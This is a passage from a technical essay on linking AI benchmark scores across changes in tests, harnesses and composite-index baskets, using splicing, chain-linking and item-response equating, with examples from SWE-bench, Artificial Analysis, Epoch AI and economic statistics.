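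Using the wrong splice doesn't always produce such an obvious error. For a model at 90%, the additive splice gives 97.7% and the log-odds splice gives 92.9%. Both figures look plausible, though they differ by nearly five points.

The overlap data can help with the choice. In the table, the points gained and the ratio both fall as the old score rises, but the change in odds is nearly constant, which supports the log-odds splice. With another kind of change, a different formula may fit better. Suppose the maintainer repairs the 10% of a benchmark's tasks that were impossible, and each model now passes them as often as the rest. A model that scored 45% now scores 50%, and one that scored 63% now scores 70%. The ratio is 1.11 for both, so a third model at 88% should rise to about 98%, but a log-odds splice fitted to the first two would give only 90.5%. If the repaired tasks were instead so easy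 that every model passed them, every score would rise by the same number of points and the additive splice would be right.

Polivka and Miller published additive and ratio factors for the labour statistics they adjusted. An additive factor leaves changes over time as they were, while a ratio factor alters them. They recommend ratio factors for comparisons over long periods, because a series may have been at a very different level in the past. For men aged 65 and over, the ratio factor was 1.69 and the additive factor was 1.93 percentage points. If their unemployment rate was 2% in the old survey, the adjusted rate would be 3.4% with the ratio factor and 3.9% with the additive factor. They offered the factors to help researchers, and the Bureau did not revise its official past figures.

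A splice can't remove the noise in the old score. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, D's 96% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of tasks alone. Lowering or raising the old score by that much gives a spliced score of about 96.6% or 97.8%. The adjustment also has its own error, and it was estimated from models that scored between 40% and 80%, well below D. Running one strong model under both rules would help more than a better formula. The log-odds splice also fails for a score of exactly 0% or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite, so the maintainer has to adjust the score slightly or run the model again.

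For a benchmark with several categories, the maintainer must also choose whether to adjust the total directly or adjust each category and then combine them. The two methods can give different totals, though the gap may be small. For the 1992 US unemployment rate, adjusting the total directly gave 7.47%, and adjusting the subgroups first gave 7.45%.

### When no splice is valid

All three formulas depend only on the old score. They therefore fail if two models with similar old scores respond differently to the change.

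A harness change on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, had this result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) normally tests models in Terminus-2, a harness that gives them only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, three OpenAI models also ran in the Codex command-line tool:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | +4.2 |
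| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | +12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | +14.7 |

An additive splice based on the average gain of 10.4 points would put GPT-5.4 at 60.9%, about six points above its actual score. To check whether noise could explain the different shifts, one can calculate

$$Q=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(d_j-\bar d)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_j^2},$$

where $d_j$ is the shift for model $j$ and $\bar d$ is the average shift. If three models truly had the same shift, $Q$ would exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time. CAIS gives no error bars, but if each score comes from a single run with independent attempts, the standard error of each shift is at most 2.6 points. That gives a $Q$ of at least 8.9, so the harness probably did help the smaller models more. Repeating the test with log-odds gives much the same answer.

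These results are also a poor guide to other developers' models. CAIS reports 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, while Anthropic reports 53.4%. This is a reason not to assume that every model does better outside Terminus-2, although it isn't an overlap study because Anthropic's figure comes from a different setup.

Splicing faces a stronger objection if two models really change places in the rankings. Each of the three formulas gives a higher new score to the model with the higher old score, so none of them can reproduce both results. In the table, mini leads nano by 0.9 points in Terminus-2 and trails by 1.4 in Codex. Those gaps are small enough to be noise, so the unequal shifts are better evidence against a splice.

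The reason for a change can also suggest that it will affect some models more than others. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the judge on its Senior SWE-bench, another programming benchmark, with a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and averages their marks, partly to ease concern that a judge might favour models from its own developer. Scores fell by around 4% on average. If the old judge did favour those models, their scores should fall more than others', and subtracting the average drop from every old score would leave part of the bias in place. Snorkel AI archived the earlier leaderboard and recommends using the latest results, which amounts to declaring a break between the old and new scores.

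Finally, the old and new rules may measure different things. The automated grader for SWE-bench Verified passes a code change if the relevant tests succeed. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid four people who maintain three of the benchmark's software projects to judge whether they would accept changes that had passed. The definition of success stayed the same when CAIS compared two harnesses, but here the maintainers could reject code that works. A factor linking the test pass rate to the acceptance rate would describe only the models in the sample, because a developer could later train a model to write cleaner code, which would raise its acceptance rate without changing its test score.

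The CPS redesign included a change of this kind. The old survey counted people as discouraged workers if they wanted a job but weren't looking because they believed none was available. The new one also requires that they looked for work in the past year, or since their last job if that was more recent, and could start a job now. Polivka and Miller estimated that the new definition halved the number, with a ratio factor of 0.500 and a standard error of 0.011. The factor is precise, but it works for other years only if the same proportion of old-definition discouraged workers would have met the new conditions. That proportion could easily change in a long recession, when more people may have given up looking over a year ago.

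### Epoch AI's re-run of SWE-bench Verified

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI made what it called a major upgrade to its version of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness, the task environments and the limits on how much text a model can process. It then retested key models. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, performance improved "significantly". The changelog doesn't list old and new scores for any model, so readers can't tell from it how large the improvement was or whether it was similar across models. Because all three changes were released together in version 2.0.0, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

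Epoch AI's default graph shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, rather than splicing in the old scores, and the page has a note about the upgrade at the top. In CAIS's tests, a change of harness affected some models more than others, so re-running models was safer than adding a fixed amount to each score. However, models without a new run drop out of the default graph, which shortens the trend. A table of the key models' scores under both versions would have let readers judge whether the older results were still usable.

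Epoch AI does give numbers for a smaller choice, which was to exclude 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. On a public leaderboard for the benchmark, GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% with all the tasks and would score 59.8% without those 16. The exclusion could move a score by 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and none of these. Epoch AI considers a large effect unlikely, because at least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. Re-grading this way takes almost no work, since it only requires leaving some saved results out of the average.

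Epoch AI followed with three smaller updates by 6 March. These upgraded the underlying software, added the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, fixed a fault in counting the reasoning text of Google's models, and tidied the way newer OpenAI models receive their tools. Epoch AI gave each update its own version number and said it didn't expect existing scores to change. It had good reason to expect this for some of the changes, which didn't apply to any model it had already tested. For the software upgrade, it could have checked by running one or two models again.

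The new series soon lost much of its value for comparing leading models. On 23 February, eleven days after the upgrade, OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination as a reason, meaning models may have seen the tasks or answers in training. By September, the top three scores on Vals AI's separate leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. A one-point shift from a new harness would exceed the 0.8-point gap between first and third place.

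## Replacing tests and weights in a composite index

SWE-bench Verified is a single test, so when its top scores bunched together above 96%, developers could move to a different one. A composite index is a weighted average of several tests, and its maintainer usually wants to keep publishing it under the same name. The maintainer therefore replaces the tests that no longer separate the top models and adjusts the weights to include the new ones.

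Statisticians call the contents and weights of an index its basket. A price index with a basket from 1990 would still track film cameras and miss smartphones. Its weights would also be out of date, because people buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. The tests in an AI index become outdated mainly because models get too good at them. If the best models score 96% on a test that counts for a tenth of the index, further improvement on it can add at most 0.4 points. A fixed basket would therefore show progress slowing even if models were improving as fast as ever.

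### Rebasing and chain-linking

The usual fixed-basket index is the Laspeyres index, which compares the cost of one old shopping list at two dates. If $p_{i,t}$ is the price of good $i$ in period $t$ and $q_{i,0}$ is the quantity people bought in the base period, the index is

$$L_t=\frac{\sum_i p_{i,t}\,q_{i,0}}{\sum_i p_{i,0}\,q_{i,0}}.$$

A statistical office that rebases the index swaps the old list for a recent one. An office that chain-links it updates the list every period and multiplies the short-period changes together:

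$$C_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{\sum_i p_{i,s}\,q_{i,s-1}}{\sum_i p_{i,s-1}\,q_{i,s-1}}.$$

Each factor compares prices in two neighbouring periods, using quantities from the earlier one. A new good can enter the index once it has a price in both periods and a quantity in the earlier one, so the index doesn't need a 1990 price for smartphones.

Rebasing can greatly change a figure. In April 2014 Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics moved the base year of its GDP figures from 1990 to 2010. Its estimate for 2013 rose 89%, from 42.4 trillion naira to 80.2 trillion, and Nigeria passed South Africa as the largest economy in Africa. The revision did not make Nigerians any richer. The old basket gave almost no weight to mobile-phone companies or the film industry, and the new one gave them a realistic weight.

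The bureau also recalculated 2010, 2011 and 2012, so users could still compare those years with 2013, but they couldn't compare 2009 from the old series with 2010 from the new one. The new method raised the 2010 figure by about 60% and the 2013 figure by 89%, so users couldn't convert old figures with a single multiplier. Scaling up the old 2010 figure by 89% would overshoot the bureau's recalculated figure by almost a fifth.

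The IMF's *Revision Policy and the Compilation and Release Schedule* advises national accountants to revise all or a large part of a series at the same time, so that an improvement doesn't create a break. It accepts simple ratios as a substitute when an office lacks the resources for a full recalculation. Nigeria's figures suggest how rough that substitute can be.

### An example with three tests

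Suppose an AI index is the plain average of tests A and B. The maintainer replaces A, which is nearly saturated, with a harder test, C. Two models have taken all three tests.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Old index (A and B) | New index (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 85 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 95 | 88 | 40 | 91.5 | 64 |

A reader who has only model 1's old score and model 2's new one sees a fall from 85 to 64, although model 2 is better on every test. Chain-linking removes the false drop. The maintainer starts from model 1's old score and multiplies it by the improvement from model 1 to model 2 on the new basket:

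$$85\times\frac{64}{50}=108.8.$$

This number is no longer a percentage. Model 1's 85 was the average share of tasks it solved in A and B, but model 2 can't have solved 108.8% of any set of tasks. The chained level also has no ceiling, so it will keep rising as long as new models beat old ones on the tests then in the basket. Setting model 1 to 100 would make it clearer that the level is not a percentage, because few people would mistake model 2's 128 for a share of tasks.

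The size of the improvement depends on the basket. Model 2 is 7.6% ahead of model 1 on the old basket and 28% ahead on the new one, because test A left little room to improve while the score on C doubled. Price statisticians often compromise by using the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the results from the old and new baskets, which gives 17.4% here. There is a good argument for doing this with prices, because both baskets describe what people bought. The weights in an AI index are the maintainer's judgement about what matters, so the Fisher index would only average two of those judgements.

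Percentage scores also have a problem that prices don't, because the maintainer could equally well count failures instead of successes. Failures fall from 15% to 8.5% on the old basket, a drop of 43%, and from 50% to 36% on the new one, a drop of 28%. Progress now looks faster on the old basket, even though the models and their answers are the same. Prices avoid this problem because they have a natural zero and nobody disputes which way to count them. Ratios of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is improving, however carefully the maintainer links them.

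The choice of basket also matters a great deal in real data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for AI services with benchmark scores to measure how quickly a given quality of model gets cheaper. The quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed (the agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. A stable leaderboard order therefore doesn't justify a change of tests to anyone who uses the scores to measure growth, though maintainers often cite it as a defence.

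### Chain drift and lost additivity

A chained index can be wrong even when every link is correct. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $4 a packet and a household buys ten packets of each. Coffee then goes on sale for $2, and the household buys 30 packets of coffee and five of tea. The next week, coffee returns to $4. The first link uses the original quantities and gives 60/80, or 0.75. The second uses the sale-week quantities and gives 140/80, or 1.75. Their product is 1.31, so the chained index is 31% higher although every price is back where it started. This error, which statisticians call chain drift, is worst when prices go up and down and the links are short, which is one reason national accountants usually chain annually.

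The same thing can happen with AI tests. Suppose a third model arrives after the change of basket and scores exactly the same as model 1 on B and C, and would also have matched it on A. The maintainer links it through model 2, which has 91.5 on the old scale:

$$91.5\times\frac{50}{64}=71.5.$$

Two models with identical abilities now have chained scores of 85 and 71.5. The maintainer can restore consistency by rescoring every model on the new basket, but then model 1's published score of 85 has to change too.

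After chaining, the category scores also no longer average to the total. Suppose the index has two categories, reasoning (test A, later replaced by C) and coding (test B). Chaining the reasoning category alone gives model 2 a score of $90\times 40/20=180$. Its coding score is 88. The average of the two is 134, but the chained total is 108.8. Both calculations are correct, and neither figure can be used to check the other. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has this problem with inflation-adjusted GDP, and its tables include a "residual" line for the gap between the total and the sum of the components. To explain how much each category contributed to a model's lead, a maintainer should calculate the contributions within one basket.

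### The Artificial Analysis index from version 3 to version 5

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is the best-documented example of repeated rebasing in AI. Its version history, in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, goes back to January 2024. The table lists the larger changes since September 2025, with the top score reported for each version.

| Version | Start | Tests added or upgraded | Tests removed | Top score |
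|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | None listed | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 50 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | IFBench | 60 |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Not given |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking | 53 |
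| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 58 |

Version 4.0 kept seven of the ten tests in version 3.0 and dropped the three covering general knowledge, programming puzzles and competition mathematics. The replacements covered professional work such as making slides and spreadsheets, factual recall with a penalty for made-up answers, and research-level physics. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50, and that the firm estimated the index's margin of error at less than one point. The drop was intended to leave room for later models. On CritPt, the physics test, the best model scored 11.5%. If CritPt had a tenth of the weight and replaced a test on which that model scored 90%, the swap alone would lower the model's index score by almost eight points.

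Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised agents to 34% and cut general to 18%. The new version of GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, became the largest component at 20%. Version 4.2 cut GDPval-AA to 10% and τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, from 14% to 5%, and raised general to 30%. Version 5.0 returned to four equal categories, some with new names, and dropped GDPval-AA. Over the same period, the share of the index with private questions or answers rose from 20% to 60%.

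Category scores are no safer to compare across versions than the total score, because the tests in each category can change. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, was in the scientific reasoning category in version 4.3, but its replacement, HLE-Diamond, is in the general category in version 5.0. GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents, moved from the general category to knowledge work.

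In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis kept the category weights but changed the tests within the categories. Terminal-Bench kept its 10% weight, but the firm replaced version 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and, as it explained in a post on X, also changed the harness. A reader who checked only the weights would miss these changes to the coding category.

Artificial Analysis didn't publish a table of old and new scores with these releases, but its announcements include enough models to build a small one. The first column of scores covers versions 4.1 and 4.1.1, from June to August 2026, and includes figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave in July. The second covers version 4.3.

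| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 | 0.75 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 | 0.62 |

The six models stay in the same order, but they lose between 10 and 16 points each, a spread too wide for rounding to explain. The ratio of new to old scores also varies between models. Shifting every model's log-odds by the same amount doesn't fit either, because MiMo's odds fall much further than the others'. The estimated rate of progress therefore depends on which version of the index is used. Claude Opus 5 is 50% ahead of MiMo on the old scores and 96% ahead on the new ones.

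The change to version 5.0 was harder still to link, because some scores rose while others fell. GPT-6 Astra went from 53 to 57, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, went from 44 to 32. Tests that Artificial Analysis kept without replacing or upgrading their questions make up only 35% of the new index by weight. Two new tests, each weighted at 15%, account for at least 9.6 points of the 25-point gap between the models. Astra scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, and 42% on FrontierCode, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the code. The best released open-weight model scored 13% and 28%, respectively.

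One model can need different adjustments at different settings. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum reasoning effort grew from 10 points to 20. No single multiplier would convert both scores.

Version 5.0 also used a hard subset of the revised CritPt, for which Artificial Analysis left out 30 of the 70 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both solved all of the omitted questions, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. Leaving out the easy questions would then nearly double the gap between them, from about 6 points to 11.

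For AA-Omniscience, the factual-recall test, Artificial Analysis did report how the same models scored on both versions. Scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, but the median fall was only 0.6. This gap suggests that a few models lost much more than the rest, but Artificial Analysis didn't name them in the announcement.

AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces ratings rather than percentages, so Artificial Analysis must also choose how to convert them for its index. It subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656, which adds 9.8 points to its index score at a 15% weight. Dividing by 2,500 instead would lower the index score by about two points, even if the model, tasks and weights stayed the same. The firm says it may update the 500 and 2,000 as models improve.

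It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, because ratings shift as new competitors arrive. This keeps old totals stable but makes the index slightly less additive, even within a single version. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, calculates category scores from the published test results and warns that their average can differ from the official total, partly because the rating on a model's page keeps changing after the one used in its total is frozen.

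### Finding a rebasing from outside

The economists Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) encountered all these changes when they needed a consistent measure of model quality for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, their study of how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue. They collected monthly copies of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from the Internet Archive, starting in April 2024. They report that the firm rebased the index under an unchanged name at least five times, in addition to three named versions. The median ratio of new to old scores for the same models ranged from 0.56 to 0.88.

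To detect a rebasing, they divided the later score of each model that appeared in two successive copies by its earlier score. A single model's score can change because somebody retested it or fixed a fault. But if the median ratio suddenly drops to 0.7, most of the models have moved together, probably because of a new scoring rule. The method would miss a change that raised half the models' scores and lowered the rest.

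They found shifts in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026. Each came the month after a numbered release in Artificial Analysis' version history: 2.1 and 2.2 in August 2025, 3.0 in September, 4.0 in January 2026, 4.1 in June, and 4.2 and 4.3 in September. Monthly copies would show a change up to a month late, so the firm had probably documented all five. "Under an unchanged name" is therefore fair only in that the chart was still called the Intelligence Index. People who saved the scores without the version number had no warning of the changes.

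For their main results, Zhang and colleagues estimated model quality from the separate tests with an item-response model. As a check, they also chain-linked the composite index with a regression,

$$\ln I_{m,c}=q_m+s_c+e_{m,c},$$

where $I_{m,c}$ is the index of model $m$ in copy $c$, $q_m$ is the model's quality, $s_c$ is the scale in force when the Archive made the copy, and $e_{m,c}$ is the error. A rebasing that multiplies every score by 0.7 changes only $s_c$, so the quality estimates stay the same. In the three-test example, this regression puts model 2 ahead of model 1 by 17.4%, the same as the Fisher compromise.

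The rankings from the chained index and the item-response model agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99. However, the regression assumes that a rebasing multiplies every model's score by the same factor, and in the change from version 4.1 to 4.3 the ratios ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 among only six models. The chained index is therefore good evidence of which models are better, but much weaker evidence of the size of the differences between them.

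### What happened to the older models

A maintainer can avoid linking by scoring every model under the new rule. Artificial Analysis did this in August 2026, when it moved all its published results to version 4.1.1. Earlier rebasings must also have covered many existing models, because Zhang and colleagues were able to calculate ratios. In July the firm could still say which companies had led the index since late 2022.

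Version 5.0 covered far fewer models at first. On 2 November, six days after the launch, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site had a total score for the new version. He kept the version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field and let readers sort by either version, without trying to convert one into the other. Globaia, which publishes charts about the pace of AI, switched from the index to one from Epoch AI that links tests statistically. It explained in a note under its chart that version 5 "re-scored only the newest models", so the chart could no longer go back to 2023.

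Artificial Analysis hasn't said why so few older models have new scores, but cost is a likely reason. In June the most expensive available model on its index cost $1.78 per task, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04. Regrading saved answers is far cheaper, and when CritPt improved its grader in November, the firm regraded every model it had tested on the new version.

Readers have trouble finding old scores. When the newsletter writer datamager wanted to know how much the best model had improved since January 2025, Artificial Analysis no longer displayed its old leaderboards, so datamager rebuilt the history from the Internet Archive. The top score on the index had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the models were clearly better.

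Artificial Analysis has since created a separate index for tracking AI progress. In June it described its Intelligence Index as a measure for both assessing models and tracking AI progress. In October it described the index as a measure of what models can do on tasks that reflect real-world use today, and launched the Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Most charts of capability over time in its *AI Trends* now use the Progress Index, while the comparisons of current models use the Intelligence Index.

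This arrangement is better than chaining the old index. A test that every candidate passes doesn't help a buyer choose a model in November 2026, and the firm can now drop such a test without distorting a trend line. The drawback is that people have to distinguish between two numbers, and they can still easily make the mistake of plotting the better-known one over time.

### Hugging Face's new leaderboard in 2024

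Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, faced the same decision two years earlier with its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard averaged six tests and had drawn two million visitors in a year. By mid-2024 the best models scored close to humans on those tests, partly because answers had leaked into the models' training data. The company launched a second leaderboard with six harder tests.

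According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. The new leader, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2, averaged 43.02. Scores on the new tests were lower partly because the questions were harder and partly because guesses were less likely to be right. The old general-knowledge test, MMLU, had four options per question, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. Its replacement, MMLU-Pro, has ten, which lowers that to about 10%.

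Hugging Face replaced every test at once, whereas version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index kept seven of its ten tests. Hugging Face's old and new leaderboards therefore had no tests in common. But the company kept the old leaderboard running alongside the new one, so models listed on both could be used to compare them, and readers could still look up old scores quoted in articles.

A formula for converting old scores would still have been a bad idea, because it would have carried over any advantage models had gained from leaked answers. Some of the models that fell furthest may have ranked high before because of such leaks, and Hugging Face had built the new leaderboard partly to remove that advantage.

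## Linking scores through shared tasks and shared models

When Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard, readers could still compare old and new scores through the models listed on both versions. Exam boards have long had a similar problem, because they need new questions each year as students learn the old ones, and no two sets of questions are equally hard. They use equating, which adjusts scores so that results from different versions of a test are interchangeable. The SAT and the ACT, the main US college admission tests, use it so that a student who gets an easier version gains no advantage.

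Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes two common ways to collect the data. A testing agency can give the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of students. The groups are equally able on average, so a difference in their scores comes from the tests. Or the agency can repeat some old questions, called anchors, in the new version. If this year's students do better on the anchors than last year's did, they are probably more able, and the agency can allow for that when it works out how hard the new questions are.

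Equating works only if both versions measure the same things in the same way. Connecting less similar tests is called linking, and it needs stronger assumptions. Most AI cases require linking, because a new benchmark is usually harder than the old one and often covers different work.

### A scale with no natural zero

To separate a model's ability from a test's difficulty, statisticians use item-response models, in which an "item" is a question or task. A common one gives the probability that a model passes a task as

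$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time. A steeper slope means that the task separates models near its difficulty more sharply.

The predictions depend only on $a(\theta-b)$. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged, and so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The data can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is, so the analyst has to choose both, as Celsius and Fahrenheit did for temperature.

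If an analyst fits two versions of a test separately, each gets its own zero and unit. Two constants convert one scale to the other:

$$\theta_{1}=A\,\theta_{2}+B,\qquad b_{1}=A\,b_{2}+B,\qquad a_{1}=\frac{a_{2}}{A}.$$

Shared tasks supply the constants, because a task that hasn't changed should have the same difficulty once both estimates are on one scale. Here are three shared tasks from an invented benchmark:

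| Shared task | Difficulty on version 1's scale | Difficulty on version 2's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The ratio of the standard deviations gives the unit, $A=1.0/0.8=1.25$. The averages are 0.5 and −0.4, so $B=0.5-1.25\times(-0.4)=1.0$. A new model with an ability of 0.8 on version 2's scale therefore has an ability of 2.0 on version 1's.

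The maintainer can now estimate the new model's score on version 1, which the model never took. Version 1 consisted of the three shared tasks and a very easy one, with a difficulty of −1.5, that the maintainer later dropped. If all four have a slope of 1, the new model should pass them 97%, 92%, 82% and 62% of the time, from easiest to hardest, for an average score of 83%. Unlike the additive and ratio splices, this method can't produce a score above 100%.

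Shared models work in the same way as shared tasks. If two old models have abilities of 0.5 and 1.5 on the first scale and −0.4 and 0.4 on the second, $A$ and $B$ have the same values as with shared tasks. A single shared model would fix the level but leave the unit unknown. Real estimates contain noise, so a maintainer needs more than two shared models.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to measure changes in achievement over time. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that 17-year-olds' reading scores fell so much between 1984 and 1986 that nobody found the result credible. The fall was equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Nine-year-olds' scores fell less, and 13-year-olds' scores rose slightly.

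NAEP had reused questions from 1984, but in different positions in the test booklets and next to different questions. It had also tested students 22 days earlier in the year and asked them more questions about their backgrounds. The first investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out faults in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the changes to the test, and had no data to estimate their effect.

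Haertel chaired a separate panel of 15 experts that also blamed the changes. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that the panel found a much wider spread between strong and weak readers in 1986 and suspected that the changes had hurt weaker students most. It also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was unusually high because tougher graduation rules had led more students to drop out before the test. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the declines were real and pointed to a shift away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. That is a fair point about a two-year fall, but it doesn't show how large the real change was.

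In 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 reading tests to comparable groups of students to separate the effect of changing the test from a change in the students. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) described the plan. Because both groups took the tests in the same year, a gap between their scores would measure the effect of the test. Subtracting that gap from the apparent fall between 1984 and 1986 would leave the change in the students. In a hypothetical case, if scores had fallen by ten points and the 1986 test gave scores eight points lower than the 1984 test, the students' reading would have declined by only two points.

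The full analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), found that most of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Reading had declined slightly at all three ages, including among the 13-year-olds who had seemed to improve, and by 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that officials still left the 1986 results out of the trend because nobody fully understood them. The experiment had distinguished the effect of changing the test from real changes in students' reading, but it did not isolate one change that explained the whole effect.

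The analysts concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also advised NAEP to use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments, which gives two measurements of its difficulty before a trend depends on it.

NAEP now has a main assessment that can follow changes in teaching, and a long-term trend assessment that keeps its questions and procedures stable. Ho, a testing expert, describes a paradox with the second kind: a test that never changes becomes a poor measure of what students are learning now. In 2004, NAEP dropped science from the trend assessment, mainly because much of the content was badly out of date. It also updated the reading and mathematics tests that year, ran the old and new versions in parallel, and found that the results differed by only a few points.

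### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Globaia now uses for its chart, applies item-response methods to whole benchmarks, treating each as one task with a score between 0 and 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, partly to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations in progress. Both uses require reliable score gaps between models as well as a reliable ranking.

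The data come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI relies on the other two sources to reduce that bias. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's ability. The index can compare two models that took different tests if other models' scores link those tests.

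Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))},$$

where $C_m$ is capability, $D_b$ is difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is slope. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A splice that added the same number of points on both benchmarks would miss this difference.

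While fitting the model, Epoch AI fixes a temporary zero by making the difficulties add up to zero, and a temporary unit by making the slopes multiply to one. A scale like that would shift with every new benchmark, since adding a very hard one raises the average difficulty. Epoch AI therefore converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150:

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m=130+20\times\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

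These two models have no margin of error on the published scale because the conversion moves Epoch AI's uncertainty about their abilities into every other model's score.

When Epoch AI adds results, it refits all the data, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Suppose the raw capabilities of Sonnet, GPT-5 and a third model are 0, 2 and 3. With Sonnet pinned at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the third model's ECI is 160. If a new benchmark raises the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.2 and leaves the others alone, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the third model drops to 157.3. The further a model is from the two pinned ones, the more such a change shifts its score, so the newest models' scores are the most sensitive. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should also give the date of the data.

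Epoch AI has said it may revisit the two calibration points. A reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to keep the values of 130 and 150 as benchmarks are added. Choosing new values would do little harm by itself, because every score would be rescaled or shifted in the same way, but a chart that mixed old and new scores would be wrong.

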